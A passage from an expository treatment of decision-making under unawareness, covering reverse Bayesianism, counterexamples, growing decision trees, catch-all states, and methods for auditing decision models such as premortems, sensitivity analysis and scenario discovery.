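Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways for awareness to grow, with the example of a tenant deciding whether to keep renting her flat or buy one. She wants to know which choice would let her make ends meet. At first she considers only whether her rent will go up. She then realises that her landlord might sell the flat, and later that interest rates might rise, which would affect her only if she buys.

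| Stage | Possibilities if she rents | Possibilities if she buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Rent rises; rent does not rise | The same two | 4 |
| After thinking of a sale | Rent rises; rent does not rise; flat sold | The same three | 6 |
| After thinking of interest rates | The same three | Each of the three, with higher interest rates or without | 9 |

Steele and Stefánsson treat a possibility as a combination of simple statements that the person considers consistent. An expansion, such as thinking of a sale, adds new combinations that are incompatible with all the old ones and leaves the old ones unchanged. A refinement, such as thinking of interest rates, splits old possibilities into more specific ones by adding statements to some of the combinations. For example, "buy, and rent rises" becomes "buy, and rent rises, and interest rates rise".

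A farmer who planned only for drought and normal rain would expand his model by adding floods, which neither possibility covered. A conservationist whose model covers every case by asking whether a moth eats a cactus would refine it on realising that the moth might eat native plants, because she would be dividing possibilities she had already included. If a model has a catch-all, adding a new possibility takes the form of a refinement, as when a tenant splits "landlord sells" off from "something else happens".

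The distinction affects where the probability of a new possibility comes from. Before the tenant thought of a sale, her probabilities for the rent added up to 1, so she can give a sale a positive probability only by lowering at least one of them. Thinking of interest rates doesn't force her to change the probability of a rent rise, since she can divide it between the new, more specific cases.

### Keeping the old ratios

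Under Bayes' rule, someone who learns something in the ordinary way rules out the states that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion. Suppose the tenant gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a higher, unchanged and lower rent. If she learns that the rent will not fall, the first two become 0.625 and 0.375, and their ratio is still 5 to 3.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the opposite case, in which a person adds states instead of removing them. They called it reverse Bayesianism. As Steele and Stefánsson state it, if *A* and *B* are incompatible events that the person already considered and gave positive probabilities, then

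P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*),

where P gives her probabilities before her awareness grows and P⁺ gives them afterwards. Suppose the tenant thinks that her rent will rise with a probability of 0.6 and will not rise with a probability of 0.4. If she then thinks of a sale and gives it 0.1, the old probabilities become 0.54 and 0.36. The same rule produced the 0.48 and 0.32 in the larger cactus table. It does not settle how probable the new event is.

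The events have to be incompatible because people usually sort possibilities in more than one way. Suppose the tenant also gives a probability of 0.5 to having noisy neighbours. Thinking of a sale lowers her probability of a rent rise from 0.6 to 0.54 but gives her no reason to change her probability of noisy neighbours. She therefore makes no mistake in letting the ratio of the two probabilities fall from 1.2 to 1.08.

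Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choices. Their central idea is that a discovery should not change how a person ranks options on the assumption that one of the old states is true. Before the tenant thought of a sale, she was indifferent between a bet paying $2 if the rent rises and one paying $3 if it does not, since each was worth $1.20 on average. Suppose both bets are now void if the landlord sells. If the tenant is still indifferent, she must still consider a rent rise one and a half times as likely as no rise.

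In their model, each state assigns an outcome to every option. The original cactus table has two options and three different outcomes, so there are 3² = 9 states. If the conservationist discovers a fourth outcome, such as ruined native plants, there are 4² = 16 states, the old nine and seven new ones. If she discovers a third option instead, there are 3³ = 27, because each old state splits into three according to what the new option would lead to. The model therefore covers new options as well as new outcomes. When only an option is new, the rule leaves the probabilities of the nine original states unchanged.

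### Discoveries that change the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson discuss a counterexample from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair British ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and seeing a lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead.

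The coin is still fair, so heads and tails should both stay at 0.5. The ratio of heads to lion was 1, and reverse Bayesianism requires it to remain 1. But then lion would have the same probability as tails, which leaves no probability for Stonehenge. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1, for example, the probability of a lion falls to 0.4 and the ratio of heads to lion rises to 1.25.

Other counterexamples involve discoveries that count as evidence. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's, you see your partner, who said she had to work late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Somebody then suggests that they are planning a surprise birthday party for you. Learning of this possibility makes an affair seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although you had already considered both. Similarly, nineteenth-century physicists had views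 about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and hearing of Einstein's special theory of relativity would have changed the odds they gave each answer.

A defender of the rule could reply that the old statements have changed their meaning, so the hypothesis about light that physicists considered before Einstein was not the one they considered afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, since a physicist would naturally say that she had changed her mind about the same hypothesis. A defender could also divide the experience into two steps, in which the person first becomes aware of the party and keeps her old ratios, then realises that the party explains what she saw and changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens at the second step to prompt the change. The two-step reply also fails for the coin, because keeping both ratios at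 the first step gives Stonehenge a probability of zero, which no later use of Bayes' rule can raise.

A weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity, keeps the old probabilities only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. The rule fits the case of the physicists, who can keep their old views about light on the assumption that Newton was right, but it doesn't fit the case of the coin. The old possibilities, heads and lion, now have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Given that one of them occurs, the probability of a lion is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, but the rule requires 0.5.

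Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is probably no general rule of this kind. They keep a restricted version of reverse Bayesianism, in which the ratio of *A*'s probability to *B*'s stays the same if Awareness Rigidity holds for both events and the discovery favours neither. For example, the possible sale of the flat is irrelevant to whether the neighbours will be noisy or quiet. They acknowledge that this version follows logically from its conditions, so it describes when the old ratios stay the same but does not require anyone to preserve them.

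Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, instead separates the new distinction from the new evidence. In his example, a patient assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to diseases A, B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient first divides the probability of C between the variants, say 1/8 each, and then uses Bayes' rule to remove C2. He ends with 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, but C has become less likely relative to both. Piermont shows that, unless the old probabilities already excluded the evidence, this procedure is equivalent to two conditions on the old events. The first is that impossible events stay impossible. The second is that the ratio between the probabilities of two possible events changes only if the evidence rules out part of one of them, and an event that the evidence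 leaves whole never becomes less likely relative to the other.

The coin is not a counterexample to Piermont's rule, because "tails" and "lion" were originally two names for one event, which has now split in two. Tails keeps its probability of 0.5, and the rule leaves open how much of that goes to lions. But all his events are subsets of one fixed set of states, so awareness grows only by refinement. His rule also barely constrains the response to evidence that cuts across every old event. If such evidence rules out only part of each of A, B and C, the patient may assign almost any probabilities to the three diseases, depending on how he splits each one's old probability between the part ruled out and the part that remains.

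### Expecting to discover something

These rules apply after a discovery. Karni and Vierø's second model, published in 2017 as *Awareness of Unawareness*, describes a person who expects to discover something but does not know what. It adds a "none of the above" outcome to the list. With two options and three known outcomes, there are then sixteen states. In nine of them, both options lead to known outcomes, and in the other seven, at least one option leads to something the person cannot describe. If her choices satisfy the model's axioms, we can infer from them how likely she thinks an unknown outcome is and what utility she gives it.

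It is less clear what that utility measures. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Karni and Vierø interpret it as how much the person likes being surprised. Steele and Stefánsson think people can often base it on more than that. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried the technique on the scale needed to counter climate change. A policymaker could give the catch-all a low utility because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often disrupted natural and social systems.

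An observer can sometimes infer from her choice what she expects of the unlisted possibilities. Suppose she would prefer to use the technology if any of the events on her list occurred, but she decides against it. If she maximises expected utility, she must expect the unlisted possibilities to be much worse with the technology than without it. If the technology is better by 28 on average across the listed events and the catch-all has a probability of 0.1, she must expect the unlisted possibilities to be more than 252 worse with it. She can also use a catch-all within a single event, by dividing "severe smog" into "severe smog and nothing else unusual" and "severe smog and something else". But if she suspects that every event on her list involves details she cannot describe at all, she has no fully specified case to compare with, and the method no longer works.

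Steele and Stefánsson also propose a rule, Awareness Reflection, for people who expect their awareness to grow. It requires a person's current probability for an event to equal the average of the probabilities she might have once she is more aware, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, provided that nothing else about her changes.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to go to the beach. She gives probability 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather she cannot think of. If she were certain that she would give sun only 0.3 once she thought of it, a bookmaker could exploit her. He sells her, for 40 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it is sunny, and buys it back for 30 cents after she has thought of the other kind of weather. She considers each price fair at the time, and she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. Steele and Stefánsson give a longer series of bets that exploits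 her when she is unsure what her future probabilities will be.

Awareness Reflection allows her to expect her old ratios to change. She may think it equally likely that she will give sun 0.6 and cloud 0.2, or sun 0.2 and cloud 0.6. Each averages 0.4, so she satisfies the rule, even though she is certain that she will come to think one is three times as likely as the other.

The rule has a counterpart for preferences. If the policymaker expects that she would oppose solar radiation management once she understood it better, she should not favour it now. Otherwise she would be willing to pay now to prevent herself from acting on her better understanding. Both rules require her to be able to predict how a discovery would change her mind without knowing what the discovery is. Neither applies to experiences that alter her judgement or values in other ways, as a drug might. The rules keep her present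 probabilities and preferences in line with those she expects to have, but they don't help her fill in the catch-all if she has no idea how a discovery would affect her.

### Odysseus and the growing tree

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) starts from a model that grows as the person learns. A decision tree represents a series of choices and events as branches, with outcomes at the ends. Hammond calls a tree enlivened when it gains branches that the person had not foreseen. His example is Homer's story of Odysseus, who has to sail past the Sirens' island on his way home and gets advice from the sorceress Kirke (Circe). Hammond draws the problem as four successive trees.

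| Tree | What is new | Best plan in this tree | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sailors | – | Sail near the island | Arrive early |
| Kirke's warning | Sailors who hear the Sirens stay on the island and die | Avoid the island | Arrive late |
| Kirke's first advice | The crew can plug their ears with wax, and so can Odysseus | Sail near with wax | Arrive early |
| Kirke's final advice | The crew can tie Odysseus to the mast with his ears unplugged | Sail near with the crew's ears plugged and Odysseus tied up | Hear the Sirens and survive |

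Kirke's warning adds a danger to the decision tree, which changes the best first move from sailing near the island to avoiding it. Her later advice adds options that make the danger avoidable, so sailing near the island becomes the best move again. The earlier sailors chose correctly within their tree, which left out the danger, and died on the Sirens' island. With the second tree, which included the danger but not the later options, Odysseus would have survived, but he would have arrived late and never heard the song.

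Other writers, including Hammond himself in 1976, have used the story to illustrate changing tastes, because a sailor who hears the Sirens no longer wants to leave. This change affects how he should read the second tree, which includes a point where he has heard the song and can either sail on or stay. If he assumes that he will choose whatever he now thinks best, he will expect to sail on, and going near the island will come out as the best option. To get the right answer, he has to replace that choice with a prediction of what he will actually do.

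In Hammond's formal version, a decision tree can grow in two places. New branches can replace an outcome that used to be final, as when Odysseus learns that more can happen after he nears the island. An unexpected event can also interrupt the path between two points, after which the person either continues as planned or enters a new part of the tree. The new branches can also grow.

### Cutting a tree short

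Most decision trees are too large to analyse in full, so people cut off some of the branches. Hammond calls the result a truncated tree. At each cut, the person writes down what Hammond calls a subjective evaluation, which is her estimate of the expected utility she would have calculated for the missing part if she had been able to analyse it.

She can then use backward recursion, working from the ends of the tree to the beginning. She starts with the utility of each final outcome and the subjective evaluation of each cut. Where an event determines which branch comes next, she takes the probability-weighted average of the branches' values. Where she chooses the branch, she takes the highest value. The number she reaches at the start is the value of the best plan.

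In the version of the problem without the pest state, suppose the conservationist is choosing between releasing the moth and spraying the targeted chemical, which is worth 75. If she releases the moth, it has a 0.6 probability of eating the cactus, for a utility of 100. If it fails, she will have to decide what to do next, but she has not worked out her options, so she cuts the decision tree there and gives that point an evaluation of *e*. Releasing the moth is then worth 60 + 0.4*e*, which exceeds 75 when *e* is above 37.5. If she assumes that she will do nothing after a failure, *e* is 20 and she should spray now. If she realises that she could still spray later, *e* is 60 and she should release the moth first.

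Hammond recommends pruning the tree after each decision, enriching it, and then deciding again. If the moth fails, the conservationist removes the branches in which it succeeds, along with those for the options she rejected. This leaves her more time to study what remains. She can analyse the branch she had earlier cut short, add any options she has since learned of, and choose the best next step in the richer tree.

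Enriching can also begin before the first decision. Hammond describes an agency considering whether to deepen a village well. After comparing costs and benefits, it may realise that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. It then has the new option of paying for a groundwater survey before it drills.

Even an expert can make a serious mistake by skipping the enriching step. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a threat of immediate checkmate in a game against the computer program Deep Fritz. He said afterwards that he had worked out the line several moves earlier and rechecked it after each move. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become fixed on his earlier plan and failed to update his picture of the game. This is a guess, and Kramnik himself said he could not explain the mistake.

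### One list of every state

Hammond mainly objects that earlier work on unawareness usually relies on a single set of states large enough for any model the person might come to use. Karni and Vierø's 2017 model has such a set, because "none of the above" completes the list of outcomes. Hammond thinks a person can know she is unaware of something and still be unable to build a usable model on a complete list. The rules of chess fix every possible position, but nobody can analyse them all, and he considers it unreasonable to assume an all-knowing analyst even there. He therefore lets the set of states grow in ways nobody can predict.

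His mathematics does not fully solve the problem. He recognises that a tree that could never grow further would raise the same difficulty as an all-inclusive set of states. But he analyses only finite trees, which stop growing after finitely many steps, so each process ends with a final set of states and outcomes. His results about rational choice apply to that final tree, which a person in the middle of the process doesn't have. Everything she has not foreseen must enter her calculation through the subjective evaluations.

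Whether this improves on a catch-all depends on how she gets those numbers. Chess programs can estimate the value of a position by playing many partly random games from it and averaging the results, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The estimates are informative because the rules are known and every simulated game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The conservationist has less information, but she can describe the situation at the cut: the moth has failed, the cactus is still there, and she has a certain amount of money left. She can ask what other people did in similar situations and how it turned out. A catch-all gives her no such description to start from.

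Her evaluation is therefore less arbitrary than a catch-all's utility if she cut the branch to save work. If she cut it because she has no idea what might happen there, the two numbers are equally hard to justify. Both reasons apply to most evaluations, since even a familiar situation can contain surprises. Hammond concedes that full rationality would require justifying the evaluations as well as the probabilities and utilities that the usual theory takes as given, but his theory justifies neither.

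Hammond also keeps a form of reverse Bayesianism, on which the old probabilities should return on the assumption that no unforeseen branch appears. This is essentially Awareness Rigidity, so Mahtani's coin is a problem for it as well. He replies to Steele and Stefánsson that their counterexamples show the limits of studying only belief changes that come from adding or cutting branches in trees where every probability is positive. He thereby concedes that people sometimes have good reason to change their beliefs in ways his trees do not cover.

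### Revising a model after a surprise

A person can also be wrong about how the things on her list affect one another. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies people who choose according to a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. In this theory, a person may be certain of a false model. If she observes something she cannot explain with it, she switches to fallback beliefs, which she need not know in advance.

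They illustrate this with a story from British-ruled India, in which a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes and doesn't consider that they might breed them. In the numerical version, he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. People breed cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escape, and the resulting utility is −5. Since his model cannot explain the increase in cobras, he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

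The governor discovers his mistake from the result of his own choice. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with an imaginary tribe who believe that the sun will not rise unless they perform a ritual every morning. They always perform it and the sun always rises, so they never see anything that contradicts their model. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. The same is true of a conservationist who keeps uprooting cactus because she wrongly believes that the moth would not eat it.

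If chance plays no part and the true model is among those the person could turn to, they prove that her behaviour eventually settles into a steady state, though possibly a mistaken one. If chance does play a part, she may never settle. Suppose she is sure that one of two actions succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but does not know which, when in fact both succeed half the time. Whichever action she keeps choosing comes to look like the 50 per cent one, so she switches between them forever.

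In an extension of the theory, the person knows that her models may be incomplete. She assigns each action its own probability of producing a surprise, and assigns a single value, *v*, to surprises in general. Suppose the conservationist thinks the probability of a surprise is 0.2 if she releases the moth and 0.05 if she keeps the status quo. Looking only at the present decision, releasing the moth is worth 0.8 × 68 + 0.2*v*, and the status quo 0.95 × 40 + 0.05*v*. Releasing the moth is better as long as *v* is above about −109.

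This is simpler than a catch-all with a separate utility for each option, because she has to estimate only one value. But it assumes that a surprise from one option is as good or bad as a surprise from any other. She may reasonably think that an unforeseen effect of uprooting would be easy to reverse, while an unforeseen effect of an insect that breeds and spreads would not.

### When the unknown does not cancel out

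People often assume that a catch-all contributes equally to every option. In a 2025 series of essays on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this assumption fails for someone who wants to do the most good impartially, counting the effects of her choice on everyone, everywhere and at any time in the future. Most of those effects are ones she has never thought of or can describe only vaguely.

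The assumption would be reasonable if she had no evidence either way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives such a case in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Helping somebody across the road may change who is born centuries from now, but for every way this could turn out badly, there is an equally plausible way it could turn out well. DiGiovanni thinks large decisions are different because their known effects give the decision-maker many conflicting reasons to expect the unknown ones to favour one option or the other. She has no principled way to weigh these reasons, so an estimate of exactly zero would be as arbitrary as any other single number.

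He therefore represents the contribution of unknown effects as a range. Suppose the listed effects favour one option by 25, and the unknown effects could reasonably add anything between −1,000 and 1,000 to its advantage. Its total advantage then lies between −975 and 1,025. Since this range includes both large positive and large negative numbers, he concludes that she should suspend judgement about which option is better in expectation.

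One reply is that a rational person should settle on a single best guess, however uncertain she is. On the standard theory, she has precise probabilities and utilities for the catch-all too, so the two options have definite expected utilities and the theory again gives a recommendation. But her guess is no less arbitrary, and a slightly different guess could reverse the recommendation.

Steele and Stefánsson's policymaker suggests another reply, learning from how earlier surprises turned out. This works best when the effects that matter resemble those already observed. A century of biological pest control gives the conservationist some idea of what an imported insect might do to her district. It offers much less evidence about the total effect of a choice on the distant future, because nobody has observed the total effect of any earlier choice.

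The conservationist can deal with the problem more easily if she cares only about her district. Suppose every possible outcome there has a utility between −200 and 100, and she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.05. At worst, the catch-all lowers the moth's expected utility by 0.05 × 300 = 15 relative to the status quo. The listed effects raise it by 0.95 × 28 = 26.6, so the moth is the better choice whatever the catch-all contains. If utilities could instead reach a million in either direction, she could be sure of this only if the catch-all's probability were below about 0.000014. DiGiovanni's argument therefore has little force against decisions with limited stakes where one option is clearly better on the listed effects. It is much harder to answer for somebody who counts every consequence of what she does. Doing nothing would not help her, because it also has consequences she has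 not thought of.

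## Checking a decision model before maximising

A catch-all represents what the conservationist cannot foresee, but her table also omits things she could describe now if asked the right question. A model audit is a search for such omissions before anyone computes the best option. It starts with the draft table and a record of where its options, states, probabilities and utilities came from. The auditor applies several tests, each suited to particular kinds of omission, and ends with a revised table and a list of unresolved doubts.

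Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, divides a decision into structuring, which produces the table, and choosing from it. Decision theorists have proposed many rules for people who lack precise probabilities, and nearly all concern choosing. A rule that uses a whole set of probabilities, for example, still needs a finished list of options and states. Engineers and policy analysts who advise on water supplies or climate change have concentrated on structuring. Some of their methods have no recognisable choice rule, which Helgeson thinks is partly why decision theorists have overlooked this work. When a list of options is poor, improving it may help more than adopting a better rule.

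### Rules for changing the table

The philosopher Martin Peterson describes transformative decision rules, which turn one decision table into another by changing its options, states, probabilities or values. A choice rule, such as maximising expected utility, instead selects an option from a table. In his textbook chapter *The Decision Matrix*, Peterson uses a table with two options and two states to represent the decision whether to pay $100 to insure a $100,000 house against fire. Adding a row for a third option, fitting a smoke alarm, would transform the table.

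*Transformative Decision Rules* (Peterson 2003) lists several rules of this kind. The principle of insufficient reason gives states equal probabilities when there is no reason to think any is more likely than the others. Luce and Raiffa's merger of states combines states if each option has the same outcome in all of them. The de minimis principle removes states with negligible probability.

Applying these rules in the wrong order can remove a state that matters. Suppose the conservationist has split the pest state, which has a probability of 0.2, into five states according to which native plant the moth attacks. Each has a probability of 0.04 and the same utilities as the original state. She also removes any state with a probability below 0.05. If she merges the five states first, the pest state stays in the table and releasing the moth is worth 14.4. If she removes improbable states first,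 all five disappear and releasing the moth is worth 68 again.

*Order-Independent Transformative Decision Rules* (Peterson and Hansson, 2005) uses a single axiom with two parts to characterise the sets of rules for which order makes no difference. First, applying one rule and then another must produce a table at least as good as applying the second rule alone. Second, if a rule has already been applied, applying another and then repeating the first must not improve the table further. The conservationist's rules violate the first part, because removing states and then merging gives her a worse table than merging alone.

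Peterson also argues that, in general, no representation of a problem is strictly better than all the others. An auditor therefore can't check a table against the one correct version, and has to judge whether each proposed change is an improvement. She can use the axiom to help reject bad combinations of changes, but not to decide which option to add.

### When a model is good enough

An auditor could refine a table forever, so she needs a sign that it is good enough. The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips calls a model requisite when its form and content are sufficient to resolve the problem. One sign of this, he writes in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, is that the people building the model have no new intuitions about the problem. The other is that the person responsible for the decision has lost her initial unease about what to do.

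Phillips developed the idea while advising a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. Over 11 months, the board had repeatedly refused to change the design. Phillips interviewed the managers and drew a decision tree that included the arrival of rival technology, the company's own research and future sales. Seeing the tree reminded the managing director that a previous new product had had a troubled introduction. The tree had left out this uncertainty, so they added it.

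But both signs depend on what the participants can think of. The students in Gettys's parking experiment stopped listing ideas without realising how many good ones they had missed. A group whose members all overlook the same thing may run out of intuitions quickly. Unease is also an unreliable guide, since a person can feel sure of a bad plan. Phillips describes how Robb Wilmot, head of the computer company ICL, tried out different assumptions about how to divide £200 million among alternatives to mainframe computers, then suddenly announced that he knew what to do. Phillips never found out what Wilmot decided, so the story is evidence that the model reassured him, but not that he chose well.

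### Varying the numbers

Sensitivity analysis measures how far the probabilities or utilities would have to change before a different option came out best. In the manufacturer's decision tree, the new design had an expected value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million. Three board members disputed some of the figures. The new design still came out best with any two of their sets of changes, but not with all three. Since no member believed all three, the board approved the new design without agreeing on the figures.

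The European Medicines Agency used the same method in 2009 when deciding whether to approve H1N1 influenza vaccines at the end of September or wait a month for fuller trial results. The model predicted 216,500 deaths and serious illnesses with early approval and 291,547 with the delay. Waiting would have been better only if the probability of the disease being moderate was above 0.84, which nobody at the first meeting believed. The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic turned out to be milder than that of 1918.

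With this threshold, the experts knew which probability to argue about. But the tree compared only two dates. As with the cactus table, varying the numbers could not have revealed a better option outside the model, such as early approval only for high-risk patients.

The value of information, the most a person should pay to learn something before choosing, has the same limit. The manufacturer's new product had a 0.6 probability of a smooth introduction, in which case its expected value would be £88.8 million. Its overall expected value of £81.6 million implies £70.8 million for a troubled introduction. If the director could learn in advance that the introduction would be troubled, he would keep the old design, with its expected value of £77.2 million. His expected value with this information would be 0.6 × 88.8 + 0.4 × 77.2 = £84.16 million, so the information was worth at most £2.56 million.

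The director asked Phillips whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million, the difference between 88.8 and 77.2, to ensure a smooth introduction, and Phillips agreed. The limit should have been £7.2 million, the difference between 88.8 and 81.6, because without the extra spending the director would still have chosen the new design, at 81.6, over the old one. The mistake probably did no harm, since the director expected to come close to a smooth introduction for less than half of the £11.6 million.

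The director thought of the new option, paying for a smoother introduction. The calculation only showed how much would be lost if the introduction was troubled. An auditor can use large gaps between branches in the same way, to find where a new option would be especially valuable.

She cannot rely on the value of information to find a missing state, because the calculation gives no value to learning about a possibility she has left out. In the original cactus table, learning whether the moth will eat the cactus is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 − 68 = 8. But the table has no state in which the moth becomes a pest, so studying its diet to learn whether it will is worth nothing. If she adds the pest state and still compares only release with the status quo, the same information is worth 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 40 − 40 = 22.4.

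### Imagining that the plan has failed

Finding a missing state requires looking beyond the table. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a premortem. Before a team commits to a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Each member privately writes down reasons for the failure, then the team reads them all out and revises the plan. The exercise gives members permission to mention weaknesses they had kept quiet about.

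The premortem draws on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events set in the past or the future, some described as certain and others as possible. People gave more reasons for an event when they took it as certain, and more of those reasons were specific incidents. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference by itself. This suggests that a premortem works because people stop debating whether the plan will fail and start looking for causes.

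Mitchell and her colleagues studied the number and kind of reasons people gave, but did not test whether the reasons were correct. Klein therefore overstated their finding when he later wrote that the technique makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared premortems with other ways of criticising a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and found that the premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is useful when a plan is poor but would be harmful if the plan were sound.

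A premortem is well suited to finding missing bad states, and it can also expose a missing attribute. For example, someone might imagine that the native plants have died, which is a missing state, and that the neighbours are angry, which shows that the model left out the neighbours' opinion. A premortem is less likely to expose a missing option, because a plan can succeed completely even when a better one was overlooked.

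An auditor can also test the model's wording by describing the same outcomes differently and asking the decision-maker for the utilities again. If the answers change, the first description may have distorted them. But Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, cautions that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. Somebody who calls a glass half empty may be hinting that it used to be full. Philosophers and psychologists have not agreed on how to tell which differences in wording a rational person should ignore. The auditor should therefore ask what the decision-maker inferred from each description before calling either set of utilities a mistake.

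### Several small worlds at once

Simon French, a decision analyst, suggests building several models when people cannot agree on one or cannot give sensible probabilities to the most important uncertainties. In his scenario-focused analysis, the analyst describes a few contrasting futures and builds a small world for each, with its own states, probabilities and utilities. The decision maker then compares how the options perform in each world. French does not average the results, because a few scenarios do not cover every possible future and so have no probabilities that sum to 1.

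Suppose the conservationist imagines one future in which the rules on weedkillers stay the same and another in which the government bans the targeted chemical after a year. In the first, spraying is worth 75 and uprooting by hand 40. In the second, the cactus grows back after the ban, so spraying is worth 30 and uprooting is still worth 40. She can now see that the better choice depends on government policy, which had no column in her tables. She might then look for a plan that would still work after a ban.

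Parallel models are most helpful for finding states and assumptions that are easy to miss in a single model. Each scenario changes several things at once, so the analyst has to ask what else would be different. The method can still fail if every scenario makes the same mistaken assumption. If all six of the conservationist's futures assumed that the moth eats only prickly pear, they would not help her find the pest state.

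### Searching for conditions that defeat a plan

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation start with a plan and search for conditions in which it fails. Their approach, called robust decision making, reverses the usual order, in which experts forecast the future and planners then design options to suit it. Helgeson explains that planners who trust an overconfident forecast will consider too narrow a range of options.

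A study of Boston's water supply by Casey Brown and colleagues is a simple example of the reversed order. The plan was to leave the existing reservoirs as they were, and the target was a 95 per cent chance of meeting the city's demand in any year. The researchers used a model of the reservoirs to work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would miss the target. This divided all the modelled climates into two states, "too dry" and "wet enough". The researchers needed to estimate the probability of the dry state only after this step. Climate scientists can estimate that probability more credibly than they can forecast the region's climate in detail.

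With more uncertainties, nobody can draw the dividing line by hand. David Groves and Lempert studied water planning in southern California with a model that had 16 uncertain inputs, including population growth and the cost of using water more efficiently. They ran the model at 500 combinations of these inputs to compare 24 plans. For the plan that looked best under the state's projections of demand, they counted a failure wherever another plan beat it by more than a set amount. An algorithm then searched for simple regions that contained many of the failures, a technique called scenario discovery.

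It found two such regions, which Groves and Lempert could describe with only three of the inputs. In one, demand grew quickly and the plan supplied too little water. In the other, demand stayed low and the plan supplied too much. Together the regions contained 75 per cent of the failures. They were rough summaries, since the plan succeeded in 39 per cent of the runs in the first region and 37 per cent in the second.

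Once planners know the conditions under which a plan fails, they can change it or add precautions. Helgeson describes a proposal for Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam that includes noise insulation for residents near a new runway and a rule that raises landing fees for polluting aircraft if emissions rise by more than 10 per cent. Planners must then test the revised plan, because it may fail under different conditions. If the test compares plans with each other, adding a new plan can also make an old one fail where it previously passed.

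Scenario discovery is good at exposing combinations of known factors that nobody had thought to consider together, but it cannot expose a factor that the model omits. The California study held the climate constant, so none of its 500 runs could reveal a failure caused by climate change. The resulting table has a third state for everything outside the two regions, but that state covers only the remaining combinations of the 16 inputs, not unforeseen possibilities.

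The resulting table is also a poor basis for expected utility. "Too dry" covers a year-on-year reliability of 90 per cent as well as one of 30 per cent, and no single utility fits both. The states also depend on which plan the analyst tested, which may bias the comparison towards or against that plan. Helgeson notes that analysts can address this bias by repeating the search starting from other plans. This produces several tables for the same decision, whereas many decision theorists expect deliberation to settle on one.

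### Allowing for a mistaken analysis

However carefully somebody checks an analysis, it may still be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to include this possibility when an argument concludes that some event is very unlikely. Let X be the event and A the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A unsound) × P(A unsound).

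An expert who reports the result of her analysis gives only P(X given A sound). If that number is tiny, the second half of the formula, which covers the case where A is unsound, can matter far more than the first. Ord and colleagues mention the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. More precise arithmetic based on the same assumption would not have corrected the prediction.

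Suppose an entomologist tells the conservationist that the moth has a probability of 0.001 of becoming a pest. She gives that outcome a utility of −1,000. On these figures, releasing the moth is worth 0.999 × 68 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 66.9, well above the 40 for the status quo. But she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his analysis is unsound, for instance because he tested too few native plants. In that case she would fall back on the record of similar insects, 30 per cent of which became pests. The probability of a pest is then

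0.001 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0309,

about 31 times his figure. Releasing the moth is now worth 0.9691 × 68 − 30.9, or about 35, so she should keep the status quo.

If the entomologist refined his estimate to one in a million, the combined probability would still be about 0.03. A second, independent analysis would help her more. If it lowered the probability of an unsound analysis below about 0.084, releasing the moth would again be better than the status quo.

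The formula protects against misplaced trust in a small probability, but the conservationist cannot use it to discover that the pest state is missing, because she has to name the event before she can apply it. She also needs the probability of a pest if the analysis is unsound. Records of similar cases can supply that probability for insects, but perhaps not for an unprecedented technology.

The economists Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci build the same worry into the choice rule. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, first circulated in 2020, the decision maker has a set of probability models and suspects that none of them is exactly right. She therefore considers other probability distributions too, and penalises each according to its distance from the nearest model in her set. In one version, the value of an option is

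V = the minimum over *p* of [expected utility under *p* + λ × distance from *p* to the nearest model].

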